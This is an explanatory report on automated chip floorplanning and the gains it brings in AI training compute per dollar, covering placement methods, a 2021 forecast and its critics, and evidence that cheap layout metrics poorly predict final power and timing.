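# Automated chip floorplanning and training compute per dollar: how large the gains are and whether they shrink

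## What a floorplan is and how it affects the cost of computation

A floorplan is the arrangement of a chip's large components on its rectangle of silicon. Engineers settle it after they have decided what the circuit does and before software positions the small logic elements and draws the wires between them. Researchers have tried to automate floorplanning since the 1960s, and since 2020 some have used machine learning, including on Google's AI processors. A better floorplan can make a chip faster, smaller or less power-hungry. It is harder to establish whether it also makes training AI models noticeably cheaper, because the layout is only one of many things that determine the price of a computation.

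### From specification to tapeout

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and within what power and cost limits. Architects then make the main design choices, such as how many arithmetic units to include, how much on-chip memory to provide, and which paths data will take. In an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, these choices set how many operations the chip can perform per clock cycle before layout begins.

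Logic design comes next. Engineers describe the circuit's behaviour in a language such as Verilog, stating what each register (a small store for a few bits) receives at each clock tick. A synthesis program translates this description into logic gates that the chosen factory can make, and produces a netlist, which lists the circuit's components and the connections between them. A sample netlist that Lienig uses for teaching has three gates and five connections, or nets, and one entry records that the output of gate x goes to the first input of gate z. A netlist does not give the positions of the components or the lengths of the connections.

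The components are either standard cells, which are small logic elements such as a single NAND gate, or macros, which are large pre-designed blocks, most often memories, that occupy the layout as one piece. Standard cells far outnumber macros. *Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists 132 macros and 168,551 standard cells for a version of Ariane, an open-source processor that placement researchers often use as a test case. Commercial chips are far larger. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes a chip as dozens of blocks, each with its own netlist, and puts modern netlists at millions or billions of nodes.

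Floorplanning sets the shapes and positions of the blocks and of the macros inside them. Related planning steps fix the chip's external connections and power grid. *VLSI Physical Design*, a standard textbook (Kahng, Lienig and colleagues, 2022), describes a design flow in which this work begins before the final netlist exists. A trial synthesis estimates how much area each module needs, and the planner adds empty space for wiring and for components that later steps will insert or enlarge. Floorplanning ends once the macros have fixed positions, before the positions of the standard cells are fixed. Most research on automating floorplanning is about placing macros.

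Standard-cell placement comes next. Software first finds rough positions for all the cells, allowing some overlap, and then snaps them into rows. Another program builds the clock tree, the network that carries the clock signal to every register. Routing then assigns each connection to a track on one of the metal layers above the silicon. Throughout, timing analysis checks whether signals arrive soon enough, and the tools resize gates or insert amplifying cells, called buffers, when signals arrive late. The last step before manufacture is verification, which checks that the layout matches the netlist and that all wires have the widths and spacings the factory requires. The finished design then goes to the factory, which is called tapeout.

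If timing analysis finds too many violations, the designers go back and change the floorplan. According to Kahng and colleagues, experienced people make this repair with little or no automation. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that human designers wait up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate one manual placement, and repeat the cycle for months. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Re2MaP* that human experts still largely decide the final macro layout in industry, partly because each project has its own rules about which macros belong together, which way data should flow and which regions must stay clear.

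### Why position matters

Lienig's lecture slides for *VLSI Physical Design* include an exercise in fitting three blocks into the smallest possible rectangle. Block A has an area of four units and can be a 2 × 2 square or a strip, block B has an area of two, and block C has an area of three. The blocks fill a 3 × 3 square exactly if A is a square, B lies on top of it as a 2 × 1 strip, and C stands beside both as a 1 × 3 column. Placing the same shapes side by side without rotating them would need a 5 × 3 rectangle, and six of its fifteen units would be empty.

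The arrangement also changes the length of the wires. Chip wires run horizontally and vertically, so the distance between two blocks is the horizontal distance plus the vertical distance. From the centre of A to the centre of C, this is 2 units in the compact arrangement and 4 in the row. The row therefore needs twice as much metal to connect A to C, although the netlist is identical.

A longer wire has more electrical resistance and more capacitance, which is the amount of charge that the circuit must move to change the wire's voltage. Both slow the signal. In a bare wire the delay grows roughly with the square of the length, since resistance and capacitance rise together. Designers therefore break long wires up with buffers, and delay then grows in proportion to length. Kahng and colleagues give the delay of an optimally buffered wire as

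t = L · (R_B·C_w + R_w·C_B + √(2·R_B·C_B·R_w·C_w)),

where L is the wire's length, R_B and C_B are the resistance and capacitance of a buffer, and R_w and C_w are those of the wire per unit of length. On this formula, doubling the distance from A to C doubles the delay. The buffers also take up area and draw power.

The slowest path between two registers limits how fast the clock can run, so one badly placed macro can slow a whole block. Shortening a wire on a faster path doesn't raise the clock speed, but it still saves energy, especially if the wire switches often, because every change of signal charges or discharges the wire.

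The floorplan also affects how crowded the wiring is. Each region of the chip has room for a limited number of wires. When a region needs more, the router must send some on detours, which makes them longer, or the designers must spread the components out, which makes the chip larger. Macros worsen crowding because they usually reserve several metal layers for their own internal wiring. Shi and colleagues add that irregular macro layouts leave notches where standard cells fit poorly, and that the power grid often cannot reliably reach cells in the narrow gaps between macros. Designers commonly push macros towards the edges to reduce these problems. Goldie and Mirhoseini (2020), in *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that their trained program also did this, leaving the centre open for standard cells, and that the layout shortened the wires between macros and cells without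 excessive crowding.

Engineers summarize these effects as power, performance and area (PPA), and they can partly trade one for another. If a layout's signals arrive early, designers can raise the clock speed, or keep the speed and use smaller gates that draw less power. Area affects cost directly because wafers have a fixed size, so fewer large chips fit on each one.

### Methods for automatic placement

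Even tiny circuits have too many possible arrangements to try them all. Lienig calculates that a complete search for 20 cells in a single row would take 77,147 years at a millionth of a second per arrangement. For many layout problems, no known algorithm guarantees the best answer in reasonable time, so practical programs look for good layouts without proving that they are the best.

Partitioning methods divide the netlist into smaller groups, usually so that few connections run between them, give each group its own region of the chip, and solve the regions separately. This makes large circuits manageable, but the early divisions constrain every later step, and Mirhoseini and colleagues warn that a poor one can ruin the final result. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) also note in *RollPlace* that circuits of varied structure are difficult to split into relatively independent parts.

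Simulated annealing is named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts from an arbitrary layout, makes a small random change, such as swapping two blocks, and computes a score from wire length, area or other quantities the designer wants to minimize. It keeps every change that lowers the score and some that raise it, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the increase in the score and T is a "temperature" that the program lowers step by step. If Δ is 1, the program keeps the change 37% of the time at a temperature of 1, but only about one time in 22,000 at a temperature of 0.1. Accepting worse layouts early on lets the search leave a mediocre arrangement that no single swap would improve. Many annealers change an encoding of the layout instead of the block coordinates. One such encoding, the sequence pair, is two orderings of the blocks. If A comes before B in both, A lies to the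 left of B, and if A comes first only in the first ordering, A lies above B. Any shuffle of the orderings therefore yields a layout without overlaps.

Mirhoseini and colleagues dismiss annealing and related search methods as too slow for modern netlists, but Shi and colleagues say that industry widely uses this family of methods to place macros because they are flexible and robust. Much depends on how many objects the program has to arrange. Zhou and colleagues' macro placer, Hier-RTLMP, greatly reduces that number by first grouping the netlist into clusters that follow the structure of the design.

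Analytic placers treat the coordinates of every component as continuous variables. They approximate wire length and crowding with smooth formulas, then follow the slope downhill, moving all the components at once. Most cells start in dense heaps and spread across the chip over many iterations. *RePlAce* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) describes one such placer. Its descendant in the open-source design software OpenROAD solves equations for electrostatic forces, according to OpenROAD's *Global Placement* documentation. In effect, the components repel one another like electric charges while their connections pull them together. DREAMPlace builds on the same line of work and treats placement like training a neural network. Cell positions correspond to the network's weights and wire length to its error, so standard deep-learning software can run the optimisation on graphics processors. The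 survey *Machine Learning for Electronic Design Automation* (2021) reports that DREAMPlace is more than forty times faster than programs on ordinary processors. Analytic placers are weak at handling rules that are hard to express as smooth formulas, such as a requirement that certain macros line up or stay out of a region, and their layouts typically need repair afterwards.

Learned placers use experience from earlier layouts. In the method of Mirhoseini and colleagues, now known as AlphaChip, a neural network places macros one at a time on a grid. A simpler program then positions clusters of standard cells, and the network receives a single score based on estimated wire length, congestion and density. Over many repetitions, the network adjusts its choices to improve the score, which is called reinforcement learning. Training on several chip blocks is meant to give it a head start on new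 ones. A single score at the end gives little information about which of a hundred decisions was wrong, so later systems such as MaskPlace score every step by the wire length it adds. Shi and colleagues observe that this often bunches the macros together and harms PPA. They also note a shortage of training data and unresolved doubts about whether the methods transfer to real industrial designs. In *RollPlace*, Zhou and colleagues use a tree search to revise complete layouts, because a macro placed badly early on distorts the position of every later one. *EGGPlacer* (2026) uses diffusion models, the kind of network best known for generating images.

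The families overlap. AutoDMP runs DREAMPlace repeatedly and tunes DREAMPlace's settings with a statistical search, and *Re2MaP* combines an analytic initial placement with an evolutionary search that enforces the designers' rules. A learned placer competes with both human designers and other automatic methods, which are also improving.

### Training compute per dollar

Training compute per dollar is the number of useful operations for training AI models that a dollar of hardware and running cost buys. Over the working life of a chip it comes to

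(peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in service) ÷ (purchase cost + running cost),

where utilisation is the share of the peak that training actually achieves. Take an invented accelerator with a peak of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40%, which costs $30,000 to buy and $10,000 to run for four years. It delivers about 1.3 × 10^18 useful operations per dollar.

Peak performance is only one factor in this ratio. Suppose a chip spends half its time waiting for data from outside memory. If a better layout lets the clock run 10% faster but the memory is no faster, peak performance rises by 10%, while useful work per second rises by just under 5%.

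Performance per watt leaves out the purchase price. If the $10,000 running cost is all electricity and a new layout cuts power use by a tenth at the same speed, performance per watt improves by 11%. But the total bill falls only from $40,000 to $39,000, so training compute per dollar rises by 2.6%.

The cost of designing the chip is a one-time expense that the maker spreads over every copy. This expense is a real burden because transistor counts grow faster than designers' capacity to handle them. In the opening chapter of *VLSI Physical Design*, Kahng and colleagues put growth in transistors per chip at about 41% a year, the pace of Moore's law, and growth in the number a designer can handle at around 21% a year. Software that produces the same floorplan in less time reduces the design expense but does not change the finished chip's speed or power use. If the invented accelerator cost $500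 million to design and sold a million copies, cutting the design cost by a tenth would take $50 off the $40,000 bill for each chip. Faster design can also bring a better chip to market earlier, but this ratio does not include that benefit because it is computed for a single chip.

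## A forecast of ten percent, then five, then two and a half

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, guessed how much automated floorplanning would add to training compute per dollar. Mirhoseini and colleagues had just published their floorplanning results. According to a commentary on their paper, Google was using the resulting floorplans in its next AI processors, and the rest of the semiconductor industry was likely to try to replicate the work. Kokotajlo asked readers of the online forum LessWrong how much this mattered, in a question titled *ML is now automating parts of chip R&D*.

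His own guess was that automated layout would raise training operations per dollar by something like 10%, not by 100% or more. He thought a gain of 10% in the first year, a further 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third was more likely than 10% every year, with gains continuing to shrink as designers used up the easy improvements. He thought gains of this size would not change AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as matching people at most kinds of work. He granted that automation might make chip design much quicker, but he supposed expanding production was the main bottleneck. He added that he knew very little about the chip industry and asked for corrections.

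### What the series adds up to

Each year's gain multiplies the ones before it. After two years the total is 1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155, and after three it is 1.184. If the gains keep halving, the product approaches a limit:

1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.214.

A dollar would therefore buy about 18% more training compute after three years than it would have without automated floorplanning, and eventually about 21% more. If Kokotajlo meant all his percentages to refer to the original level, the eventual gain would be 20%, which is practically the same.

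The total has a limit only because the gains shrink. A steady 10% a year would multiply compute per dollar by 2.6 in ten years and keep raising it after that. If the gains keep halving, floorplanning makes every later chip somewhat better than it would have been, but has almost no lasting effect on how fast chips improve.

### The trend in performance per dollar

Chips also improve for many other reasons. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, a 21% improvement takes just under six months, and the interval gives a range of four and a half to eight months. Once all the gains in Kokotajlo's series had arrived, a buyer would get the performance per dollar that the trend would otherwise have offered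 about half a year later.

The first year's gain of 10% is about a quarter of a year's progress at the trend rate. The second year's 5% is about an eighth, and the third year's 2.5% is about a sixteenth.

Epoch AI computes its figure for each quarter as

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold),

where the sums run over 24 types of chip. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it operates on. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1.6 × 10^16. It gets the same score if it performs twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so a switch to shorter numbers does not by itself count as progress.

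The formula weights each chip by the money spent on it. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accounted for about 79% of the spending covered. The average dollar bought 2.3 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's older H100 at its 2025 price. Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times as much, but moved the average only slightly because it received less than 3% of the spending.

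Over the whole period, the average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 to 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per inflation-adjusted dollar. These two endpoints alone give growth of about 40% a year, while the 49% estimate comes from a curve fitted to all twelve quarters. Growth was uneven. It was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Kokotajlo's series would equal more than three years of progress at the slow pace and less than four months at the fast pace, so "six months" is an average over one uneven three-year period. At the rate in Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (2024), an earlier Epoch AI article, the series would equal about nine months.

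Epoch AI's measure also differs from training compute per dollar in that it uses peak performance from specification sheets, which leaves out utilisation. If a better floorplan raises the clock speed of a chip that mostly waits for memory, the measure counts the whole increase. But it ignores running costs, so a floorplan that cuts power use at the same speed and price would not change it. The prices cover only the accelerator card or module.

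Nvidia's prices reflect its profit margin as well as its engineering. If Nvidia responded to a better layout by raising the price in proportion, performance per dollar would not change. A price cut, however, raises performance per dollar even if the chip stays the same. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, this cut raised the chip's performance per dollar by about a quarter, which is more than Kokotajlo expected from the entire floorplanning series.

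Google and Amazon did not sell their chips to outside buyers in this period, so Epoch AI uses what the two companies paid their manufacturing partners. This makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside customer. It particularly affects the comparison with floorplanning, because AlphaChip is best known for its use on Google's chips. If an outside buyer had to pay twice Google's cost, the chip's compute per dollar would halve, whatever its layout.

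The 49% trend is growth from all causes, from new manufacturing processes to changes in what buyers choose. It already includes any gains from better floorplans in the chips that companies sold, so the 21%, which estimates the difference that automated floorplanning makes, cannot simply be added to it.

### The premises behind the forecast

Kokotajlo gave his first figure directly in operations per dollar, which combines a claim about layouts with a claim about costs. Written out in full, his argument has four premises and a conclusion:

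1. Automated floorplanning improves chip layouts by about a tenth in its first year.
2. The improvement passes through to training compute per dollar at about its full size.
3. Each later year's gain is half the previous one.
4. Design time is not what mainly holds back the supply of better chips.
5. Automated floorplanning therefore barely changes AI timelines.

The conclusion can hold even if the numbers are considerably wrong. The table shows how the total depends on the size of the first gain in compute per dollar and on how quickly later gains shrink.

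| First year's gain | Each later gain, as a share of the one before | Total gain | Equivalent at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1/2 | 2% | under 3 weeks |
| 10% | 1/2 | 21% | 6 months |
| 20% | 1/2 | 46% | 11 months |
| 10% | 3/4 | 48% | 12 months |
| 10% | no shrinkage | no limit | 3 months more every year |

Either doubling the first gain or letting later gains shrink by a quarter each year instead of a half would make the total gain about equal to one year of the trend in training compute per dollar. A much larger effect would require gains that hardly shrink. Whether gains shrink has to be judged from the record of placement research since 2021.

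Even a full year's improvement in performance per dollar, at the trend rate, would amount to less than a year of progress in AI. Epoch AI (2026) also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Performance per dollar, growing at 49% a year, accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so a factor of more than three must come from elsewhere, such as larger budgets and longer training runs. If developers kept their spending plans and got 21% more compute for the money, they would reach any given amount of training compute about six weeks sooner. This six-week gain supports Kokotajlo's conclusion more strongly than the comparison with chip prices does. The estimate excludes the possibility that faster design leads to a different and much better kind of chip, which is why the premise about design time matters.

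### The answers Kokotajlo received

The most detailed answer came from an engineer who had worked on checking processors for errors and on physical design, the stage that turns a netlist into a layout. The engineer agreed that the result was not a big deal and doubted it would raise performance by even 1%.

This was not because the layouts were poor. For one block, Mirhoseini and colleagues had reported a total negative slack (the total amount by which signals arrive late) about half that of the manual layout. The engineer called the results good and compared them to making a city's roads half as long. That comparison overstates the results, because slack measures lateness, not distance. Small improvements on many slightly late paths can halve the total without making any wire much shorter.

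The engineer mainly objected to the premise that layout gains carry over to performance. Shorter wires reduce only the time signals spend travelling, and the computation itself still takes time. Processors also switch to other work while they wait for memory, so shortening the wait saves less time than it seems to. The engineer gave no measurement to support the 1% figure, which covers only speed. The same block also used 4% less power than the manual version. For the hypothetical $40,000 accelerator, a 4% power saving across the whole chip would raise training compute per dollar by about 1%, even with no increase in speed.

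The engineer saw more value in reducing design time. Place-and-route software can run for a week, layout teams can have hundreds of people, and Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed to produce in under six hours what took people months. The engineer wrote that a tool that made engineers a hundred times more productive within five years would be extraordinary, but did not predict that chips would arrive much sooner. Verification would still take a long time, and companies would probably use the hours they saved to explore more designs. The engineer and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed less about whether design time is the bottleneck than the engineer's enthusiasm suggests.

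Kokotajlo pressed the engineer to estimate how many years it would take before the latest AI models ran on specialised hardware, and how much faster that hardware would be than the hardware of 2021. The engineer reluctantly guessed three years and a factor of two, counting hardware improvements from every source. Kokotajlo replied that this was no faster than the usual pace of progress. Doubling in three years is growth of about 26% a year, well below Epoch AI's later estimate of 49% a year, or a factor of 3.3 over three years. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the engineer was thinking of speed, while Epoch AI measured performance per dollar from 2023 onwards.

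A commenter whom the others called Zac gave much larger numbers. He is probably Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose forum profile lists a job at the AI company Anthropic and doctoral work on software testing and verification. Zac expected custom hardware to run new kinds of AI task 10 to 1,000 times faster, and existing ones 2 to 50 times faster. These figures are compatible with the engineer's 1%, because they describe circuits designed for a particular task, while the 1% describes a better arrangement of a given circuit. Zac called the floorplanning result a small step in a trend with large long-term effects. He also disputed the premise about design time, as he thought automation would matter mainly by shortening the wait between a new AI method and a chip built for it.

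Another commenter questioned whether such speedups could continue, arguing that the moves from general-purpose processors to graphics processors and then to Google's AI chips had worked by devoting a larger share of the transistors to useful computation. That share cannot exceed 100%, and the commenter thought the remaining gain was less than a factor of ten. Zac mostly agreed. He estimated that Google's chips were within about a factor of four of the practical optimum for their existing tasks, and thought any larger gain would need hardware designed for one specific model.

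This exchange somewhat supports the idea that gains run out, but the limit it describes applies to chip architecture rather than floorplanning. A circuit could have a nearly optimal architecture and still have a poor floorplan, or the reverse. Nobody who replied gave a figure for how quickly floorplanning gains would shrink, so Kokotajlo's halving remained a guess.

Another commenter rejected the conclusion without disputing the size of the gains, arguing that even a small improvement matters a lot in such an important and concentrated industry. The commenter also expected a future general AI to take over a task more easily if narrower AI systems already performed it, and so considered automated chip design a big deal in the long run. Kokotajlo was not convinced, because he thought a narrow system trained on simulated chips would do this work almost as well as a general one.

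## How the quality of a layout is measured

A layout has no single quality score, so Kokotajlo's first premise, that automation improves layouts by about a tenth, leaves open which measure improves. Researchers use several, from a wire-length estimate that takes a fraction of a second to tests on the finished chip. Placement programs rely on the quick measures because they have to compare thousands of layouts, but these often rank layouts differently from the slow measures that a chip's value depends on.

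### Half-perimeter wirelength

The cheapest common measure is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL), an estimate of how much wire the layout will need. For each net, the program finds the smallest upright rectangle around the endpoints and adds its width to its height. The layout's score is the sum over all nets:

HPWL = Σ [(x_max − x_min) + (y_max − y_min)].

Suppose memory A is at the point (1, 1), memory B at (5, 1), cell C at (2, 4) and cell D at (6, 5), and four nets join them. Moving D to (5, 3) shortens two of the nets:

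| Net | HPWL with D at (6, 5) | HPWL with D at (5, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| A–C | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| B–D | 1 + 4 = 5 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| A–C–D | 5 + 4 = 9 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Total | 22 | 17 |

For a net with two or three endpoints, half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) is the exact length of the shortest wire that can join them with horizontal and vertical segments. For nets with more endpoints, it can be too low. A net that joins the four corners of a square with sides of 10 has an HPWL of 20 but needs at least 30 units of wire. HPWL also ignores detours around macros and crowded regions. When Wang and colleagues laid out a version of the Ariane processor with seven different placers, the final wiring was 26% to 34% longer than the HPWL.

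Researchers often score learned placers by macro HPWL, an even simpler version based only on the macros, which can be computed as soon as the last macro is placed. Both versions weight wire on a fast path the same as wire on the slowest path, so two layouts with equal HPWL can run at different speeds.

### Proxy cost

The score from which AlphaChip learns, called the proxy cost, combines wire length with penalties for crowding. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed the parts of this calculation that Google had not released as source code. They give the formula as

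proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

The wirelength term is the average HPWL per net, divided by the width plus the height of the layout area. If the area in the example above measures 8 × 8, the term starts at 5.5 ÷ 16 = 0.34. In real designs it is closer to 0.1, because most nets span only a small part of the chip.

For the density term, the program divides the area into a grid, computes how full each grid cell is, and averages the fullest 10%. This discourages layouts that shorten wires by piling components on top of one another.

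The congestion term estimates the demand for wiring in each grid cell, separately for horizontal and vertical wires. It adds the wiring space that macros take up to the space that nets will need. Since the real router has not run yet, the program assumes that nets follow simple paths, such as an L-shaped path with one bend between two points. The term is the average of the highest 5% of these estimates for the grid cells.

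In 18 AlphaChip runs on Ariane, the terms averaged 0.106 for wirelength, 0.528 for density and 1.047 for congestion. Cheng and colleagues gave density and congestion a weight of 0.5 each because Google engineers recommended it, which makes the proxy cost 0.893. Congestion supplies more than half of this total and wirelength about an eighth. Mirhoseini and colleagues' article gives a weight of 0.01 for both density and congestion, and with those weights wirelength would supply 87% of the total. Proxy costs are therefore comparable only between layouts scored with the same weights.

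The formula has no term for timing or power, so minimising it speeds up signals only to the extent that shorter, less crowded wires do.

### Results after place and route

For a measurement closer to the finished chip, engineers fix the macros in place and run the rest of the layout software. The simplest result is routed wirelength, the total length of the wires the router has drawn. The software then computes the resistance and capacitance of each wire, estimates power, and checks when each signal arrives. It reports the lateness of the latest signal (worst negative slack, or WNS) and the total lateness of all late signals (total negative slack, or TNS).

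These figures also depend on how far the software has already fixed late signals by adding buffers and enlarging gates. A poor layout can therefore lead to extra power and area, signals that still arrive late, or both. The figures also depend on the stage at which they are measured. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported results after the tool had optimised the placement and roughly planned the wiring, while Cheng and colleagues reported them after routing and the repairs that follow it.

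The table compares six ways of placing macros, including Circuit Training, the version of AlphaChip that Google released. It gives results for Ariane and for the larger BlackParrot, a four-core processor design with 220 macros. Both designs use an open 45-nanometre cell library.

| Macro placement | Ariane: proxy cost | Ariane: power (mW) | BlackParrot: proxy cost | BlackParrot: power (mW) | BlackParrot: WNS (ps) | BlackParrot: TNS (ns) |
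|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | 0.857 | 829 | 1.021 | 4,627 | −185 | −1,041 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.752 | 832 | 0.921 | 4,524 | −156 | −1,840 |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.269 | 852 | 1.022 | 4,429 | −144 | −356 |
| AutoDMP | 1.247 | 822 | 1.007 | 4,439 | −190 | −1,183 |
| RePlAce | 1.453 | 844 | 1.346 | 4,592 | −252 | −6,723 |
| Human experts | 1.158 | 832 | 1.275 | 4,470 | −97 | −322 |

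On Ariane, the highest proxy cost is nearly twice the lowest, but the highest power is only 3.6% above the lowest. AutoDMP's layout uses the least power, although its proxy cost is 66% higher than simulated annealing's. Annealing beats AlphaChip by 12% on proxy cost, but its layout uses slightly more power. Someone reporting only proxy cost could therefore claim Kokotajlo's "about a tenth" for a layout that saves no electricity. Google's researchers dispute whether the study treated AlphaChip fairly, but the gap between the two measures doesn't depend on which method produced which layout.

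On BlackParrot, simulated annealing has the best proxy cost, but the commercial placer has about a fifth of annealing's total lateness. The human layout has the best timing and the second-worst proxy cost. The commercial placer also had better timing than all six annealing runs that Cheng and colleagues made with different random seeds, so one unlucky run doesn't explain the gap. The order of the two methods does depend on the manufacturing process. In an updated assessment published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test on a commercial 12-nanometre process, and annealing had only a third of the commercial placer's total lateness. The human layout again had the best timing, but this time it had the worst proxy cost.

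Total lateness (TNS) makes differences in speed look larger than they are. The target clock period for BlackParrot was 1,300 picoseconds. If the designers slowed the clock just enough for the latest signal to arrive, the period would be about 1,456 picoseconds with the annealed layout and 1,444 with the commercial one. The fivefold difference in TNS between these two layouts thus corresponds to a difference of less than 1% in clock speed. The human layout, at 1,397 picoseconds, would run about 4% faster than the annealed one. These conversions are rough, since the tool would make different repairs for a different target, but WNS is still the better guide to speed. TNS is more useful for judging how much repair work remains.

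Layout also affects power less than it affects wirelength. To test how sensitive each design was to macro placement, Cheng and colleagues randomly swapped macros of the same size in AlphaChip's layouts. Routed wirelength rose by 16% on Ariane and 34% on BlackParrot, while power rose by only 1.5% and 6.5%. A layout with scrambled macros is presumably worse than anything a competent designer would submit, so cutting total power by 10% through macro placement alone looks out of reach on these two designs.

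### How well cheap measures predict final ones

The table compares different methods, but a placement program needs a measure that can tell its own good layouts from its slightly better ones. To test this, the 2023 assessment collected 15 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane with proxy costs below 0.9, and the 2026 update collected 30 with proxy costs below 1.0, using a 7-nanometre academic library. Both studies used the Kendall rank correlation, which compares every pair of layouts:

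τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

A value of 1 means that proxy cost and the final measure rank all layouts identically, and 0 means that proxy cost gives no information about how the final measure ranks them.

Among the 15 layouts, proxy cost had a correlation of 0.26 with routed wirelength and 0.05 with both power and TNS. Among the 30 layouts, the correlation was 0.40 with routed wirelength, 0.32 with power, 0.09 with TNS and 0.05 with WNS. A correlation of 0.32 means that the layout with the lower proxy cost also used less power in about two pairs out of three, compared with one in two by chance.

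Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimising this proxy is not a sound strategy for physical design. The results also fit a milder reading, in which a better proxy score tends to go with shorter wires and lower power, but only weakly. With 30 layouts, chance alone would rarely produce correlations as high as 0.32 or 0.40. The choice of layouts also puts the proxy at a disadvantage, because all of them had already scored well. A measure that separates bad layouts from good ones may still fail to rank the good ones, much as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

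The evidence on timing is less settled than the coefficients near zero suggest. The 2026 update lists individual results for nine AlphaChip runs and ten annealing runs. Applying the same formula to them gives a correlation between proxy cost and total lateness of 0.72 for AlphaChip and 0.29 for annealing. Both samples are too small to give stable correlations, and all the runs use a single processor design.

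Wang and colleagues assembled a larger set of 20 circuits, including processors, a small graphics chip and network controllers, and took each from source code to a routed layout with the open-source OpenROAD tools. Older collections of test circuits often lack information this process needs. Some, for example, omit buffer definitions, so the software cannot build the clock tree. Researchers who used these collections largely had to compare layouts by HPWL and similar estimates.

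Eight of the 20 circuits contain macros. The team placed these with six methods, including AutoDMP, MaskPlace and simulated annealing, and computed the Pearson correlation between each pair of measures. This coefficient also runs from −1 to 1, but it reflects the size of differences as well as their order. The signs in the table are set so that a positive value always means the two measures improve together.

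| Measure | Routed wirelength | Power | Area | WNS | TNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro HPWL | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| HPWL | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.59 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Routed wirelength | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

Half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL) predicts routed wirelength very well, as intended. Wirelength predicts power and area fairly well, but timing hardly at all. Macro HPWL is the weakest predictor, although many learned placers optimize it directly. With at most 48 layouts, from six methods on eight circuits, a correlation coefficient must exceed roughly 0.28 in magnitude before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The timing coefficients are all smaller than that, so they are consistent with no relationship or with a weak one in either direction.

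The averages for individual methods follow the same pattern. Compared with OpenROAD's own macro placer, AutoDMP cut macro HPWL by 30% and routed wirelength by 5%, but increased total lateness by 54% and power by about 1%. MaskPlace increased macro HPWL by 68% and routed wirelength by 15%, but slightly reduced total lateness.

On one version of Ariane, AutoDMP used 27% less wire and 6% less power than MaskPlace, but its latest signal arrived 0.98 nanoseconds late, against 0.35 for MaskPlace. Wang and colleagues explain that OpenROAD inserted fewer buffers into AutoDMP's layout during timing repair, which saved power and area but left signals late. Part of the power saving therefore came from the lighter repair rather than the layout. A team that needed the chip to meet its clock target would lose some of that saving to further repairs, so a fair comparison of power holds the clock speed constant.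 The results also depend on how well OpenROAD repairs timing, and a commercial tool might have recovered more of AutoDMP's lost speed.

Rankings by proxy cost also change with the test circuits. RePlAce had a lower proxy cost than both AlphaChip and simulated annealing on each of 17 older circuits, but the highest of all the methods on Ariane and BlackParrot. Commercial tools cannot read the surviving versions of the older circuits, so nobody can check which ranking better reflects power and timing.

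### Optimising the final measures directly

If the proxies are poor guides, a program can optimise for the final measures instead, but a complete place-and-route run can take hours or days. One solution is to learn from completed runs. GOALPlace, listed in SIGDA's *2025 International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) Table of Content* (2025), uses layouts that a commercial-style flow has already routed and optimised to infer how densely cells should sit in each region. The placer targets those densities from the start. Another solution is to run timing analysis during the search. The program tries moving cells on several late paths, uses a quick estimate to shortlist promising moves, and keeps the one with the best analysed timing.

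Research competitions have moved in the same direction. ISPD, the main conference on chip layout, held a routing contest in 2025 with goals for timing, power and wiring overflow. Its test circuits came from Cheng and colleagues' assessment. *2025 ICCAD CAD Contest Problem C* (Lu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) asked entrants to improve an existing placement by resizing gates, adding buffers and moving cells at the same time.

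The ISPD contest of 2026, for which ISPD (2026) registered 36 teams, makes the choice of measure explicit. Kahng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Placement Buffering and Sizing Contest*, describe twelve test designs with between 15,000 and 1.4 million components. Entrants receive a complete placement and may resize gates, swap them for faster or less leaky versions, and insert buffers. OpenROAD then plans the wiring and analyses timing and power. The main part of the score is

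80 × improvement in TNS + 40 × improvement in dynamic power + 40 × improvement in leakage power,

where each improvement is a fraction of the result that OpenROAD's own repair program achieves. Dynamic power is what the circuit uses when signals change, and leakage is what it uses even when idle. There are also penalties for electrical violations, overcrowded wiring, long running times and moving cells too far. The organisers published these weights as provisional.

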